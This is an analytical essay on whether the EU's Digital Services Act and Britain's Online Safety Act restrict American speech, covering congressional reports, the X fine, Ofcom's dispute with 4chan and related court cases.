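Republican staff in Congress have assembled the fullest case that the Digital Services Act censors speech outside Europe. In February 2025 Jim Jordan, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed Alphabet (which owns Google and YouTube), Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Rumble, TikTok and X for their communications with foreign governments about content moderation. He added Reddit in April and OpenAI in November. The subpoenas cover messages from 2020 onwards, and the companies must keep handing over new ones. The staff set out their findings in two House Judiciary Committee reports, *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (July 2025) and *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (February 2026).

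### The committee's evidence

The committee's main argument is that the Act affects Americans' speech through the platforms' own content rules. YouTube, Facebook and TikTok each apply one set of rules worldwide, so when a platform tightens a rule to satisfy the European Commission, the change applies to Americans too, even if nobody in Europe has asked for an American post to be removed. The committee's staff object to separate rules for each country because they would be expensive, users could easily get round geo-blocks, and platforms would have to track where users are.

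The strongest documents come from TikTok. In July 2023, a month before the DSA began to apply to the largest platforms, TikTok started revising its Community Guidelines. Its staff recorded that the "primary motivation" was "to achieve compliance with the Digital Services Act". A March 2024 summary, citing the legal team's advice, again attributed the changes mainly to the DSA.

Under the new rules, TikTok would no longer recommend "marginalizing speech" on its For You feed, the main page where users find videos. This category included "coded statements" that "normalize inequitable treatment". TikTok also added rules on "misinformation that undermines public trust" and "media presented out of context". A genuine video can be presented out of context, so the committee concludes that a European law made TikTok censor true information worldwide.

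Google's internal emails concern the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, a set of commitments that several platforms first made in 2018 to limit false and misleading content. In June 2023 Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, asked the signatories whether they wanted a new working group on generative AI. A Google employee wrote that the company did not "really have a choice" about joining. A colleague explained that the Commission strongly influenced the groups' agendas and pressed companies that disagreed with it. In September 2025 Alphabet's lawyer told the committee that the DSA might endanger free expression "within and outside of the European Union". Alphabet has a commercial interest in lighter regulation, but its employees wrote the 2023 emails for each other, not for Congress.

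The staff also found that Commission officials had asked about American material. In November 2021 they asked TikTok how it would deal with disinformation as the United States began vaccinating children against Covid-19. TikTok replied that its global rules already covered such claims, and the Commission called this "fantastic". In May 2024, before Jourová met TikTok's chief executive in California, the company asked whether she wanted to discuss preparations for only the European elections or the American ones too. Her office said both. The committee infers that she wanted TikTok to censor content favourable to Trump, but the exchange shows only that she wanted to discuss the American election.

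A more serious example involves an American documentary about vaccines, which fact-checkers asked platforms to remove in November 2022. The platforms at first ignored them. According to the committee, the Commission then told the platforms to look into it and reply in writing. YouTube answered that it had removed the film for violating its policies, and the committee says the removal was worldwide.

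### How well the examples hold up

Much of the July report concerns a workshop that the Commission held in Brussels on 7 May 2025 for about 200 people from platforms, regulators, universities and civil-society groups. Participants discussed hypothetical cases, and the committee says that one of these classed the sentence "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech.

The House Judiciary Committee Democrats' rebuttal, *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)*, supplied the missing context. In the exercise's hypothetical case, someone posts a picture of a woman in a hijab with the caption "Terrorist in disguise" and repeatedly harasses a 16-year-old girl. The Commission had therefore not declared the slogan illegal in general. But the exercise described such comments as "coded language", and a moderator who learns to treat a common political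 slogan as code may remove it from harmless posts too.

The staff also argue that the Commission used the workshop to tell platforms to change their global terms, quoting a question about how platforms "should . . . review and update terms and conditions". The full question is what processes an imaginary platform called Delta should have for reviewing its terms in light of the risks it has identified. It doesn't propose any particular change or specify worldwide terms. Another question on the same list, which the staff omit, is how Delta could assess the risk of "false positives", meaning lawful posts that a platform wrongly removes. Under the written rules for the day, the Commission would take no position on any company's compliance. The February report has better evidence for the staff's argument, in workshop notes that list "continuous review of community guidelines" among the Commission's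 best practices.

The July report also says that Access Now, one of the groups that rebuked Breton in 2024, argued for the removal of "everything that can be considered as hateful and harmful", but the quoted words are from a platform employee recalling the event eight weeks later. Access Now may have said something similar, but it does not speak for the Commission. According to notes from the employee's company, Commission officials tried several times to steer the discussion away from enforcement.

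The July report's three national examples show European authorities objecting to political speech, but none shows that an American lost access to a post because of the DSA. In November 2024 a Polish state research institute flagged a TikTok post that called electric cars neither ecological nor economical, but TikTok found no violation. In June 2023 French police asked X to remove an American account's satirical post linking a knife attack in Annecy to immigration policy. X refused to remove it outside France, and the request came two months before the DSA applied to X.

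In the third case, a German user wrote "deport the whole lot of them" about a Syrian family with a reported 110 offences. German authorities flagged the post in December 2024 as incitement to hatred and violence. The post is no longer accessible, but the committee concedes it does not know why. These requests may still be bad policy, and the Polish one is particularly hard to defend because the post expressed an ordinary opinion about cars.

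The February report also covers elections inside Europe at length. Before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, TikTok's moderation guide treated statements such as "There are only two genders" as hate speech, although TikTok noted that some such opinions were common in Slovak politics. If the Commission's pressure led to that guide, as the committee believes, Slovak voters have a serious complaint, but the guide is not evidence of what Americans could say on TikTok.

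The documents about TikTok's global rules are better evidence, because they show that the DSA led TikTok to revise rules that Americans also had to follow. They do not show that the DSA required each new restriction. Article 14 obliges platforms to explain their moderation rules clearly in their terms, so part of the revision may have put existing practice into writing. One TikTok exhibit is titled "Policy Accuracy and Transparency & Community Guidelines Accessibility". In their account of the revision, the staff name no American post that TikTok removed or stopped recommending under the new rules. But if TikTok adopted its rule on out-of-context media because of the DSA, some lawful American videos probably reached fewer people.

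As in *Murthy*, it is unclear whether official pressure caused the removal of the vaccine film. YouTube already had a policy against vaccine misinformation and might have removed the film without hearing from the Commission. The order of events supports the committee's account, since the platforms ignored the fact-checkers until the Commission intervened. The DSA had only just become law and the Commission could not yet fine anyone under it, so its intervention was informal pressure rather than enforcement.

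### What the law requires outside Europe

Nothing in the DSA requires platforms to change what American users can see and share, according to an analysis by Daphne Keller for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. Keller is a former Google lawyer who has spent twenty years resisting cross-border demands to suppress speech. The law can apply to a company based in California, but under Articles 1 and 2 the company's duties concern only the service it provides in Europe.

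The Commission takes the same position. Henna Virkkunen, who became responsible for the DSA after Breton left, wrote to Jordan in February 2025 that it "applies exclusively within the European Union". The DSA relies on existing law to decide what is illegal, so it does not extend Germany's ban on Holocaust denial to other member states.

Price (2026), a lawyer at ADF International, argues the opposite in *Can’t Run; Can’t Hide*. He told Jordan's committee that speech illegal in one member state becomes illegal everywhere in practice. One of his examples is a German who received a seven-month suspended sentence for spreading a fake picture of the interior minister holding a sign that read "I hate freedom of expression". That sentence is a good reason to criticise German law. But the Commission says platforms should generally remove content only in countries where it is illegal, so the DSA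 would not normally oblige a platform to hide the picture in France, let alone in the United States.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes in *A Clear-Eyed Look at the EU's Digital Rules* (2025) that this rule has exceptions. Under the DSA's recitals, an authority can seek a wider effect if EU law itself makes the content illegal, or if the authority considers that the rights at stake require it. The authority must then respect international law and take account of other countries' interests. More than 30 digital-rights scholars from Europe and the United States raised the problem in letters to Jordan and Virkkunen in September 2025, and proposed a political agreement in which neither side would apply its speech rules abroad at the expense of citizens' rights.

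### From a German order to an American's screen

Suppose a man in Ohio writes on Facebook that the Holocaust never happened, and a German authority orders Facebook to act against the post. The authority must rely on German law, because the DSA gives nobody the power to issue such an order. Article 9 of the DSA only sets conditions, which require the order to identify the post, give reasons and a legal basis, and cover no more territory than is strictly necessary. The order would normally cover Germany alone. Facebook must then tell the authority what it has done.

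Facebook can obey by blocking the post for users in Germany. Before it banned Holocaust denial in October 2020, it handled such posts in roughly the same way, blocking them in some countries where they were illegal and leaving them up in most of the world.

Today Facebook would also check the post against its own rules and delete it worldwide. The German order may have drawn Facebook's attention to the post, but the company itself chooses to delete it in Ohio. When Facebook introduced the ban, before the DSA existed, Zuckerberg cited data on rising antisemitic violence, and American civil-rights groups had campaigned for the change.

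American law protects such choices even when a foreign government influences them. Keller cites *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), in which American supporters of democracy in China accused Baidu, China's main search engine, of suppressing their website at Beijing's request. The court ruled that the First Amendment protected Baidu's decisions about what to exclude, whatever its reason. By that logic, a platform that adopts a European standard worldwide is exercising its own speech rights, even if its American users object.

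The committee calls country-by-country moderation a "practical impossibility", but in its own French example a platform treats one country differently from the rest. Platforms also geo-block films and sports broadcasts for copyright reasons. Hiding one post is much easier than maintaining dozens of rulebooks, though, and Keller agrees that cost is the main reason companies write global rules. Global rules have also long spread American standards abroad, and users in other countries complain that platforms remove their lawful posts under American copyright law.

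The Democrats cite Commission figures showing that platforms take more than 99% of moderation decisions on their own initiative to enforce their own terms, while removals ordered by authorities make up less than 0.001% of decisions. The Democrats conclude that platforms remove illegal content almost entirely by themselves, but much of what a platform's terms forbid is legal. The figures show that direct orders matter little, but they do not test the committee's main argument that European officials influence the terms themselves.

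### What remains of the objection

The DSA's systemic-risk duties give officials who can fine a platform a reason to discuss lawful speech with it. Recital 84 asks the largest platforms to consider "information which is not illegal" and to pay particular attention to disinformation. The scholars who wrote to Jordan and Virkkunen argue that enforcement must be "content-agnostic" to comply with EU law. On this view, the Commission may examine how a recommendation system spreads material but may not use the duties to suppress lawful opinions. The scholars accept that officials could abuse the duties, and they want a more explicit safeguard. Keller also thinks better drafting could have guarded against abuse, but expects European courts to stop an official who tried to extend the law to speech in other countries.

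Breton's defence of his 2024 letter to Musk shows how much discretion these duties leave. He told Jordan that the DSA "does not regulate content", and that he had written only because Musk expected the Trump interview to bring a surge of users, who could spread more illegal content and disinformation. Breton said he would have sent any large platform a similar reminder, but gave no example of one he had sent. Jordan replied that he knew of no such letter about any other American political broadcast.

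Commission officials also press platforms outside the DSA's formal procedures. The Commission's home-affairs department founded the EU Internet Forum in 2015 to counter terrorism online. By 2023 the forum had produced a handbook on "borderline" content, meaning legal material that extremists might exploit. According to the House Judiciary Committee, the handbook's categories include "populist rhetoric", "political satire" and "anti-government/anti-EU" content. The DSA does not require platforms to follow the handbook. But at a forum meeting in December 2022, Ylva Johansson, then home affairs commissioner, referred to the new law while telling companies that their voluntary cooperation "must continue".

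The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections are also formally voluntary. They advise platforms to reduce the prominence of disinformation before a vote. According to Meta's notes of a meeting that March, Prabhat Agarwal, the head of the Commission's DSA enforcement unit, warned that platforms that departed from the guidelines would need measures that were "equal or better". That leaves a company free to choose how it addresses lawful falsehoods, but not whether to address them.

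The disinformation code has moved closer to law. Signatories of the 2018 version promised to "dilute the visibility" of disinformation. A 2022 revision had 44 commitments, including the use of fact-checkers' work, and its working groups met more than 90 times between late 2022 and 2024. In February 2025 the Commission endorsed the code as a benchmark for compliance with the DSA. A company may still refuse to sign, but Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, told signatories in September 2024 that the Commission could take a refusal into account when judging whether a platform complied. Recital 104 of the DSA already allowed this if the company gave no proper explanation.

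Some companies have refused anyway. X left the code in May 2023, and Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos. The committee says the Commission retaliated against X in October 2023 by investigating it for using Community Notes, which let users add context to posts, instead of fact-checkers. The press release that the staff cite announced only a request for information. The Commission opened a formal investigation in December 2023, and Community Notes were one of several subjects. X's departure from the code may have influenced that decision, but the timing alone does not prove it.

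National courts in Europe can sometimes go further and order worldwide removal. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland* (2019), a former leader of Austria's Green Party sought the removal of a Facebook post that called her a "lousy traitor" and a "corrupt oaf". The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that the E-Commerce Directive did not prevent Austrian courts from ordering removal worldwide, and left the matter to national law within the limits of international law. In *Google v. CNIL* (2019), the court ruled that EU data-protection law did not require Google to remove search results worldwide, but again left room for national authorities to demand it.

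Worldwide removal orders are rare. Keller knows of none against Facebook in the Austrian case, and the committee concedes that explicit global orders "have not been common". Courts have a reason for restraint, since a country that controls speech abroad encourages other countries to do the same to it. In 2024 an Australian court refused to make X delete posts worldwide that linked to footage of a knife attack, partly out of respect for other countries' laws. X had already blocked the posts in Australia. An American whose post was removed under a European order of this kind would still have a legitimate grievance. The order would come from national law, but the DSA does not rule it out.

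### The fine on X

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. The committee's July report had repeated press reports that X faced a penalty of more than $1 billion.

Price lists three grounds for the fine. Article 25 prohibits deceptive design, and the Commission found that X's blue check mark misled users. Twitter had given the mark to notable accounts after verifying them, but X sold it to subscribers without adequately checking their identity. Article 39 requires a searchable archive of advertisements, and X's archive lacked information about the ads' content and subject matter. Article 40 gives qualified researchers access to data, and X had obstructed that access. Price calls this internal company data, but *The Hidden Debate Behind a €120 Million Fine*, in The Regulatory Review, describes it as public data.

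None of these grounds concerns a failure to remove a post. The check mark comes closest to speech, because a badge conveys a message and X had decided what it should mean. X could comply by changing the badge or checking identities, without deleting any posts. Research access could affect speech indirectly, since campaigners might use the findings to demand stricter moderation, but others could use the same access to find out what X suppresses.

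Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the decision as "censoring Americans", but this does not fit the three grounds for the fine. The EU answered that the DSA has "nothing to do with censorship", which is more accurate about this fine than about the law as a whole, because the law also imposes duties concerning disinformation.

The committee and Price believe the Commission used technical breaches as a pretext to punish X for allowing more speech than its rivals. Their evidence is circumstantial. X had left the disinformation code, and Breton had publicly threatened Musk. But by August 2024 the Commission also had six investigations open against TikTok, Meta and AliExpress.

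The committee also objects that the decision requires X to give researchers around the world access to American data. If the committee has read the decision correctly, the Commission is applying the DSA beyond Europe, despite Virkkunen's assurance to Jordan. The committee could then fairly complain about jurisdiction, and perhaps privacy, but that would not make the fine censorship.

Price told the committee in early February 2026 that X might challenge the decision in the EU's courts, and X did so at the General Court later that month. Such cases are slow; Amazon's challenge to its designation under the DSA, for example, took more than two years.

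In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found under the DSA that TikTok features such as infinite scroll and autoplay were addictive, a finding about design rather than opinions. In January it had opened a new DSA investigation of X, partly over its chatbot Grok, and extended the one from December 2023. The older investigation covers illegal content and X's measures against the manipulation of information, so it is closer to the committee's complaint than the fine was. To penalise X over those measures, the Commission would have to explain what a platform should do about misleading but lawful posts.

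## Can Britain enforce the Online Safety Act against American websites?

Ofcom's dispute with 4chan is the clearest test so far of how far Britain can enforce the Online Safety Act against an American site that won't cooperate. The company behind the message board says it has no presence, operations or infrastructure outside the United States, and it refuses to pay Ofcom's fines. X, by contrast, has an Irish subsidiary and sells advertising across the EU, so the European Commission could expect to collect its fine. By the autumn of 2026 Ofcom had little prospect of collecting the fines from 4chan, though it could still ask a British court to block access to the site in Britain.

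### How 4chan came to sue Ofcom

Ofcom relied on 4chan's own publicity to decide that the Act covered the site. By Ofcom's account, 4chan advertised more than 20 million unique visitors a month and said that over 7% of its users were British, or about 1.4 million people. It used its British audience, the second largest after the American one, to attract advertisers. Judge Rudolph Contreras summarised this history in an opinion that Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026) quotes at length.

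On 14 April 2025 Ofcom sent 4chan an information notice asking for the written record of its illegal-content risk assessment and its worldwide revenue, according to Curcio (2026) in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*. 4chan says the notice cited the Act's maximum penalties, including prison. The company did not supply the information, and on 12 August Ofcom sent a provisional decision threatening a much smaller penalty of £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days.

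4chan and Kiwi Farms, a forum with a reputation for harassment, sued Ofcom in federal court in Washington on 27 August 2025. According to Taylor Wessing, they alleged that Ofcom had violated the First Amendment, the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches, and the Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination. They also said Ofcom had failed to serve some documents properly under the two countries' treaty on legal assistance. Their lawyer, Preston Byrne (2025), writes in *The Ofcom Files* that they wanted only a ruling that Ofcom's orders were void in the United States and an injunction against enforcing them there.

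The self-incrimination claim looks weak, because American courts have long held that companies have no privilege against self-incrimination. The First Amendment does not bind Britain, so the speech claim can help 4chan only once an American authority becomes involved, most obviously a court that Ofcom asks to enforce a fine.

Ofcom imposed the £20,000 fine on 13 October 2025, while the lawsuit was pending. The daily penalty then reached its £6,000 limit, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply to a member of the public. In March 2026 Ofcom added £450,000 for failing to use age checks to keep children away from pornography, £50,000 over the risk assessment and £20,000 over information missing from the site's terms of service. The total was £546,000.

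None of these fines punishes 4chan for leaving up a particular post, but American courts apply the First Amendment to more than orders to remove content. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court kept a block on part of a California law that made companies assess and report the risk of children seeing harmful material online, because it thought the state was probably forcing companies to express opinions about content. A British risk assessment is similar, so 4chan has a respectable argument against the £50,000 fine. Its argument against the £450,000 fine is weaker after *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, although the Texas age-check law in that case covered only sites where more than a third of the material was sexual and harmful to minors.

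### Why the court dismissed the lawsuit

Ofcom asked the court to dismiss the case without considering whether Ofcom had violated anyone's rights. Its main argument, quoted in MLex's *4chan lacks jurisdiction to sue foreign regulator in US, UK's Ofcom says* (2025), was that it is "a foreign state entity that is entitled to immunity". In case that failed, according to the law firm Katten, Ofcom also argued that the dispute belonged in Britain, where the Act lets companies go to a specialist tribunal, and that American courts should defer to the proceedings there. It added that Kiwi Farms had no standing, because the forum had geo-blocked British users and Ofcom had then suspended its inquiry.

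The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, an American statute, protects foreign states and their agencies from civil suits in American courts unless an exception applies. 4chan and Kiwi Farms relied on the exception for commercial activity, which lets a plaintiff sue a foreign government that has behaved like a private trader, for example by ordering goods and not paying for them.

The plaintiffs argued that only private parties may lawfully moderate content in the United States, because the First Amendment keeps the government out of it. If Ofcom was moderating content, they reasoned, it must have been doing something private. Contreras rejected this and found that Ofcom had been regulating, which private businesses do not ordinarily do. He seems clearly right, since a private company's power to delete posts from its own site does not let it demand another company's records on pain of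 a fine. The plaintiffs' reasoning would also have the odd result that a foreign government loses its immunity whenever it does something the Constitution forbids American governments to do.

Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. He wrote that the plaintiffs wanted to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". He expressed no view on whether Ofcom had violated any American's rights. The plaintiffs had complained that Ofcom could threaten Americans with fines and arrest while remaining immune itself. He answered that Congress had chosen to allow this and could change the law. Bills now before Congress would change the rules on immunity.

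Months earlier, Byrne had accused Ofcom of inconsistency for treating American law as irrelevant in its dealings with 4chan while reserving the right to rely on an American immunity statute in Washington. The two positions are compatible. Ofcom maintains that American law does not limit what a British regulator may decide in Britain. If someone sues Ofcom in an American court, that court applies its own rules to decide whether the case can proceed. British law gives American agencies a similar immunity in British courts.

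### Would an American court enforce the fines?

After dismissing the case, Contreras considered what would happen if Ofcom tried to collect. These remarks are obiter dicta, comments that a judge did not need to make to decide the case, so they bind no other court. They are still the best available indication of how an American judge would approach a claim by Ofcom.

Contreras began by pointing out that 4chan says it has nothing abroad, so Ofcom would probably have to enforce any judgment in the United States, where 4chan could defend itself under American law. He wrote that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and cited *Matusevitch v. Telnikoff* (1995), an earlier decision of the same Washington court.

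That case began in 1984, when Vladimir Telnikoff, an émigré from the Soviet Union, wrote in the *Daily Telegraph* that the BBC's Russian service employed too many people from Soviet ethnic minorities and too few ethnic Russians. Vladimir Matusevitch, another Soviet émigré, who worked for the American-funded station Radio Liberty, replied with a letter to the newspaper accusing Telnikoff of racism. Telnikoff sued for libel in London, and a jury awarded him £240,000. Matusevitch moved to Maryland, and when Telnikoff tried to collect the damages there, Matusevitch asked an American court to declare the judgment unenforceable.

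The court held that the English libel judgment against Matusevitch could not be enforced. English libel law at the time made it much easier to punish the writer of such a letter than the First Amendment allows, and the judge called the judgment "repugnant to the public policies of the State of Maryland and the United States". Maryland's highest court took the same view in 1997. The case fills a gap in 4chan's constitutional argument. The libel award did not violate the First Amendment while it remained in Britain, but an American court that forced Matusevitch to pay would have been using American public power to punish his letter.

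The precedent fits 4chan imperfectly. Telnikoff was a private person with no immunity, so Matusevitch could sue before Telnikoff collected anything, whereas 4chan must wait for Ofcom to act first. The English judgment also punished Matusevitch for particular words. A court asked to enforce Ofcom's fines would have to decide the harder question of whether demands for age checks, a risk assessment and clearer terms of service violate the First Amendment. Contreras wrote that the precedent would help 4chan only if its constitutional claims were correct. Byrne, who is 4chan's lawyer, quotes that condition in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026) and then simply asserts that the claims are correct.

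4chan may not need the First Amendment. Contreras added that American courts do not have to enforce foreign penal judgments, even those compatible with the Constitution. Chief Justice John Marshall stated the principle in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." The model statute on foreign money judgments that most American states have adopted also excludes fines and penalties. Ofcom's fines punish companies for breaching public duties rather than compensate victims, so a court could well treat them as penal. Byrne says neither side had briefed the point, which is a reason for some caution, but the rule is well established.

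American courts could refuse to collect Ofcom's fines for reasons unrelated to free speech, just as they could refuse to collect a British fine for polluting a river. Objectors who call the Act censorship will probably still present a refusal as a victory for free speech.

### Ofcom's record so far

Ofcom has written to far more American sites than it has fined. Byrne says it has targeted about 200 American platforms with "censorship orders", and Reclaim the Net, a campaign site he links to, counts 197. The label is misleading if most of these were information notices like the first one 4chan received, which did not order the site to delete anything. Byrne also says that only four sites refused, all of them his clients. If so, the others may have complied, blocked British visitors or never replied.

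Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, gave evidence on Ofcom's fines under the Online Safety Act to the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee on 20 October 2026. Tsai (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, quotes an account of the session by Guido Fawkes, a British political blog. Ofcom had issued eleven fines since March 2025, and companies had paid two. Of the sites that had not paid, four had geo-blocked the United Kingdom and three were still running unchanged.

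Ofcom has collected only two of eleven fines, but that rate is a poor measure of what the Act achieves. A site that blocks British visitors without paying its fine has still done roughly what Ofcom wanted, since children in Britain can no longer reach it through an ordinary connection. The three sites that haven't changed are clearer failures. Not every case is a dispute with the United States. In December 2025 Ofcom fined AVS Group, a pornography company registered in Belize, £1 million, and a regulator would have trouble collecting from such a company whatever American judges thought about speech.

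Dawes told MPs that if foreign courts obstructed Ofcom, there would come a point where "we won't be able to recover that money". Her statement was conditional and concerned money, and she did not accept that the Act stops applying to 4chan. Byrne reads it as an admission of defeat, and he is probably right about the practical result. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reports that Ofcom renewed its demand for the £520,000 it had imposed in March, and that Byrne replied, as he had before, with an AI-generated picture of a hamster.

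Ofcom has refused to say how much 4chan's American lawsuit cost it, saying the figure would weaken its position in negotiating future legal fees. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the cost of the case with the £546,000 at stake, although Ofcom would have had to defend itself once 4chan sued. Ofcom has also withheld internal briefings for senior managers about jurisdiction over American platforms, citing legal privilege.

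There is a case for pursuing small foreign sites even when Ofcom cannot collect the fines, because an investigation can change a site's behaviour without a payment. One of the first services that Ofcom investigated under the Act was an online suicide forum that the BBC had linked to at least 50 deaths in Britain. The forum blocked British visitors in July 2025. Parliament did not want a service like that to escape the law because its operators lived abroad. The drawback is that Ofcom uses the same powers against forums whose content is mostly lawful.

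### What Ofcom can still do

Ofcom's strongest remaining power works inside Britain, where the Act lets it ask a court for "business disruption measures" against a site that keeps breaking the law. One kind, a service restriction order, requires payment firms, advertising networks, search engines and other companies that support the site to stop doing so. If that would not be enough to prevent significant harm, Ofcom can seek an access restriction order, which requires internet providers or app stores to block the site for people in the United Kingdom. The court must consider the rights of everyone affected, including British users.

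Neither order depends on 4chan's cooperation or on an American judge. Ofcom would direct either order at companies with business in Britain, which would risk contempt of a British court if they ignored it. Byrne accepts that Britain has the sovereign right to block 4chan, and says his client has "already priced that in". In his view, the British state would then be censoring its own people instead of asking an American company to do it.

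He has a point about who would be harmed. Americans could still read and post on 4chan, while more than a million people in Britain would lose ordinary access to the site, including its large amount of lawful speech. They could object under Article 10 of the European Convention. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation after a Turkish court blocked all of Google Sites to suppress one website, which also made an unconnected academic's pages unavailable. A British court would have to consider whether blocking all of 4chan was proportionate to its failure to check ages and assess risks. Many determined users would get round the block with a virtual private network.

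Byrne expects Ofcom to ask Parliament for interim powers to block foreign sites before starting an enforcement process. Sections 145 and 147 of the Online Safety Act already let a court make interim orders when a site is probably breaking the law and the harm is too serious to wait, so Byrne is not quite right that Parliament rejected such powers when it passed the Act. A new power would have to be faster than these orders or bypass the court, and bypassing the court would raise a more serious speech objection than anything in the present Act.

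The threat of prison is weaker than 4chan's complaint implies, because the extradition treaty between Britain and the United States covers only conduct that both countries punish with at least a year in prison. Ignoring a foreign regulator's letter is not such a crime in the United States. A site operator who expected to travel to London might still worry.

Ofcom can pursue an unpaid fine as a debt in Britain, without help from American courts, if the company has offices or bank accounts there. Meta, Google and X all have staff and customers in Britain, and they earn far more from British users than a small forum does. They could in theory withdraw from the country. None has treated Ofcom's notices the way 4chan did.

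### The large companies sue in London

Meta, TikTok and X have fought Ofcom in the High Court. Their reported arguments were about cost and the limits of Ofcom's powers, not speech rights.

The first of their cases concerned information notices, the same legal tool that started the 4chan dispute. In February 2026 Ofcom told the three companies to supply detailed figures on content moderation, including how many posts they had removed or made less visible and how many users had seen harmful material. A notice from the barristers' chambers that represented X and Meta, *Amy Rogers KC, Christopher Knight KC, Rupert Paines and Hannah Slarks* (Crane, 2026), calls this a "rolling data-gathering regime". X called the request the most burdensome it had received from any regulator and said compliance would cost millions of pounds.

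Two judges heard the case on 5 October and rejected it on 30 October 2026. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that the companies had failed to show that the requests were disproportionately burdensome. The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026) quotes Meta as saying afterwards that information-gathering on this scale "goes beyond what is necessary or proportionate". TikTok said it was considering the judgment.

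X has argued differently in the United States, where it persuaded an appeals court in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) that a California law was probably unconstitutional because it made platforms report how they define and moderate hate speech and disinformation. The difference may reflect what the two governments asked for, since a count of deleted posts reveals less about a company's opinions than its definition of hate speech does. X's lawyers may also have doubted that an English court would accept the same argument, because English law has no equally strict rule against making companies disclose information. X's choice of argument in London does not prove that its speech objections elsewhere are insincere.

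Meta's other case could matter more financially. Ofcom charges large companies fees to cover the cost of regulating them. Linklaters, the law firm acting for Meta, puts that cost at about £88 million for 2026/27. Ofcom bases both the fees and the maximum fines on a company's "qualifying worldwide revenue", which the Act leaves Ofcom to define. Meta says Ofcom's definition is too broad and that only British revenue should count. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *Meta’s UK online safety fee challenge set for October; interventions accepted* that Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, and the trade group CCIA support Meta, while the child-protection group 5Rights supports Ofcom.

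Meta has a large financial stake in which revenue counts toward the maximum fine of 10%. Its worldwide revenue in 2024 was about $164 billion, so the maximum is about $16 billion if nearly all of that counts. If Britain supplied, say, 5% of the revenue, a cap based on British revenue alone would be about $800 million. The word "worldwide" in the Act is an obvious obstacle to Meta's reading, but the company can still argue that Parliament did not mean to count money with no connection to British users.

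The High Court heard the case on 13 October 2026. Meta told the judges that Ofcom had wrongly given itself the power to impose penalties of an "unprecedented level of magnitude", according to Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*. The court had not yet ruled in this case when it gave its judgment on the data demands on 30 October. If Meta wins, Ofcom may have to rewrite the revenue rules and refund some fees. The Next Web's *Meta takes Ofcom to the High Court* calls the challenge procedural and notes that Meta does not argue that the Act itself is unlawful. Meta is separately contesting how Ofcom categorised WhatsApp, and in October Ofcom opened its first formal investigation of the company under the Act.

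The large companies could have raised free expression in London, as another American organisation had already done with some success. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, challenged the government's rules on which services fall into Category 1, the group with the heaviest duties. It feared that duties designed for social networks, including one to offer users identity checks, would endanger volunteers who edit anonymously and make the encyclopedia hard to run. In August 2025 Mr Justice Johnson dismissed the claim, mainly because Ofcom had not yet decided whether Wikipedia belonged in that category.

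Wikimedia lost its case, as 4chan did, but the court, whose rulings bind Ofcom, accepted that Wikipedia makes an important contribution to free speech. Any decision that seriously restricted its operation would probably be unlawful under the Human Rights Act and the European Convention, according to a summary by LexisNexis (2025). Johnson also warned that Ofcom and the government did not have "a green light" to significantly impede Wikipedia's operations, according to The Star's *Wikipedia operator loses court challenge to UK Online Safety Act regulations* (2025). He left the foundation free to sue again if Ofcom put Wikipedia in Category 1.

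## Can American law block foreign speech rules?

When Judge Contreras dismissed 4chan's case, he noted that Congress could change the law on immunity. Two Republicans from Ohio had already introduced bills in the House of Representatives to do so. Both bills would extend the SPEECH Act of 2010, which deals with foreign libel judgments.

### The SPEECH Act

The SPEECH Act was a response to a London lawsuit against Rachel Ehrenfeld, an American writer who had accused the Saudi businessman Khalid bin Mahfouz of financing terrorism. Only 23 copies of her book had reached Britain through online sellers, but the English court accepted the case. Ehrenfeld did not defend it and lost. Critics called such lawsuits "libel tourism" because claimants could choose the country whose law favoured them.

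Under the Act, an American court may enforce a foreign libel judgment only if the foreign law protects speech as well as American law does, or if the defendant would also have lost in an American court. The party trying to collect must prove this. The foreign court's jurisdiction must also meet American standards of fairness, and a judgment against an online service must be consistent with Section 230. An American who has lost abroad can ask a federal court to declare the judgment unenforceable without waiting for the winner to try to collect.

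In *Trout Point Lodge v. Handshoe* (2013), the owners of a lodge in Nova Scotia tried to collect a Canadian libel award from a blogger in Mississippi. A federal appeals court refused to enforce it, because Canadian law protected the blogger's speech less than American law did and the owners had not shown that they would have won in Mississippi.

In 2013, England made it harder to bring libel claims against people based abroad. Allaire (2026) writes in *Wyoming's GRANITE Act Hints at Global Speech Battle to Come* that people still dispute whether the SPEECH Act contributed to the change.

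The SPEECH Act cannot help 4chan, because it covers only defamation judgments. Ofcom, a regulator, fined 4chan under the Online Safety Act without going to court.

### The federal GRANITE Act

Representative Michael Rulli introduced the GRANITE Act (Guaranteeing Rights Against Novel International Tyranny and Extortion) in the House as H.R. 10174 on 27 August 2026. The Senate bill is S. 5478. Preston Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, had published a first draft of the idea in October 2025, five days after Ofcom fined his client. Byrne (2026), in *America Strikes Back Against Foreign Censors With The Rulli GRANITE Act*, quotes the main clauses of the House bill.

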